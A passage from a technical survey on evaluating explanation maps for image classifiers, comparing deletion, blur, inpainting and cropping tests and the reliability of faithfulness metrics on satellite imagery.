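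These figures suggest that artifacts need not invalidate a deletion test that uses a strong blur. Brocki and Chung didn't include black patches, so the figures don't extend to them. Keeping artifacts small also doesn't solve the circularity problem. The linear classifier in the example has no artifacts, yet which map does better still depends on the replacement, because blacking out a region removes different information than blurring it.

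### Painting in a different class

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses inpainting to move the image toward another class rather than to restore the background. Stable Diffusion, prompted with the name of the classifier's second most probable class, fills the top-ranked 10% to 50% of the image in patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A map gets credit only if the prediction changes to that class, so a change to "jigsaw puzzle", which flat patches often cause, doesn't count.

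The prompt makes the model less likely to restore the original object, but the model may add a new object instead. Painting a wolf into the snow beside a husky may change the prediction to "wolf" without removing whatever made the classifier answer "husky". Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because the model often just adds a second object when it can fill more than that, and it may do the same in smaller areas.

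To check that the inpainted area caused the change, the evaluation runs the explanation method again on the new image, this time for the second class. The credit is the share of the new map's top regions that lie in the inpainted area or were already among the top regions for that class in the original image. This check depends on the method being tested. A program that always painted the same disc in the centre of the map would get full credit whenever the prediction changed to the second class, because its top regions would be the same for both images.

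Cohen and colleagues judge a test by how well it separates real maps from random ones. They rescale the scores of all explanation methods to run from 0 to 1, then take the difference between the real methods' average score and a random map's score. The table shows the results for three convolutional networks.

| Replacement in the test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
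| Average value per colour channel | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Inpainting with the second class | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On ResNet-50 and VGG, blur separated real maps from random ones much better than flat replacements did, but on AlexNet it did worse than deletion. On a Vision Transformer, blur, the channel average and inpainting scored about the same, at 0.54 to 0.59, and deletion scored 0.19. These results support using blur as the replacement in tests on some networks, but they don't show that an explainer produces better maps when it uses blur. A test that easily rejects random maps may still rank the real ones in the wrong order.

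The AlexNet in this experiment distinguishes only cats from dogs, so its prediction can only change to the second class. The large advantage of inpainting must come from the generated content or from the additional check, because there are no unrelated classes to exclude.

SmoothGrad's rank also depends on the test. For convolutional networks, it ranks first under deletion, blur and the channel average, while methods such as Grad-CAM rank higher under the inpainting test. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad does well in the usual tests because its top pixels are scattered across the image, and altering them produces strange images. Brocki and Chung's results count against this explanation, at least for blur on a ResNet-50, where they attribute no more than 3% of SmoothGrad's loss over the first 20% of pixels to artifacts. The inpainting test may also have the opposite bias. Stable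 Diffusion has trouble filling scattered pixels, which is why Cohen and colleagues use patches, and it can probably generate a convincing animal more easily in one large area than in many small ones.

In a user study with 22 participants and 656 responses, participants overwhelmingly preferred the maps that scored better on the inpainting test. Cohen and colleagues present this as evidence of both plausibility and faithfulness. But participants saw only the image, the prediction and the maps, so their preferences are evidence only of plausibility.

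Cropping removes parts of an image without replacing them. The saliency metric that Lindl and colleagues used for LILI crops the image to its top-ranked regions and tests whether the classifier still recognises it. When Cohen and colleagues tried a version of this test, it often gave nearly identical results for different explanation methods, except with the Vision Transformer. One likely reason is that a few scattered pixels can stretch the crop across most of the image, so different maps produce almost the same crop.

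### Reliability on satellite images

Deletion tests assume that removing important regions lowers the output, but this can fail when the evidence is spread over the whole image. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, give an example from aerial and satellite images, where one type of land often fills most of the picture. A classifier gave an image a probability of 0.90 for "agricultural land", which rose to 0.99 after they blacked out a rectangle covering part of the fields. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, the probability was still 0.98 after 10% of the pixels, 0.64 after half and 0.31 after 90%. Such a slow decline doesn't mean that the relevance map is wrong, since the remaining fields look much like the removed ones.

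Klotz and colleagues measured the reliability of ten scores for evaluating explanations, two of which measure faithfulness. They used MetaQuantus, a procedure that adds noise to the image or to the network's weights and records how the scores change. A reliable score should hardly change if the predicted class stays the same, and should get worse if the class changes. The procedure combines several such checks into a value between 0 and 1. Averaged over three datasets, the two faithfulness scores reached 0.56 and 0.60, while a robustness score reached 0.79, the highest of the ten.

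The results were weaker for images whose predicted class changed after the disturbance. One of the faithfulness scores, IROF, removes whole segments in order of relevance, much like a deletion test on superpixels. On a dataset of satellite images with ten spectral bands, the original explanation had a better IROF score than the disturbed image's explanation in only 1% of comparisons where the class had changed.

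Klotz and colleagues then varied IROF's settings on the same dataset. When IROF removed the most relevant segments first, its reliability was 0.64 with the mean value as the replacement, 0.61 with black and 0.58 with what they call a uniform replacement. Removing the least relevant segments first, still with the mean value, raised it to 0.75. The order of removal therefore made more difference here than the replacement did, although they didn't try the reverse order with black or the uniform replacement.

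They say the mean value works better because it produces fewer out-of-distribution images, and the reverse order works better because it keeps the decisive regions in place until late in the test. But MetaQuantus checks only how a score changes under noise. It doesn't compare maps made with different replacements, so a deletion test could be highly reliable by this standard and still favour maps made with its own replacement.
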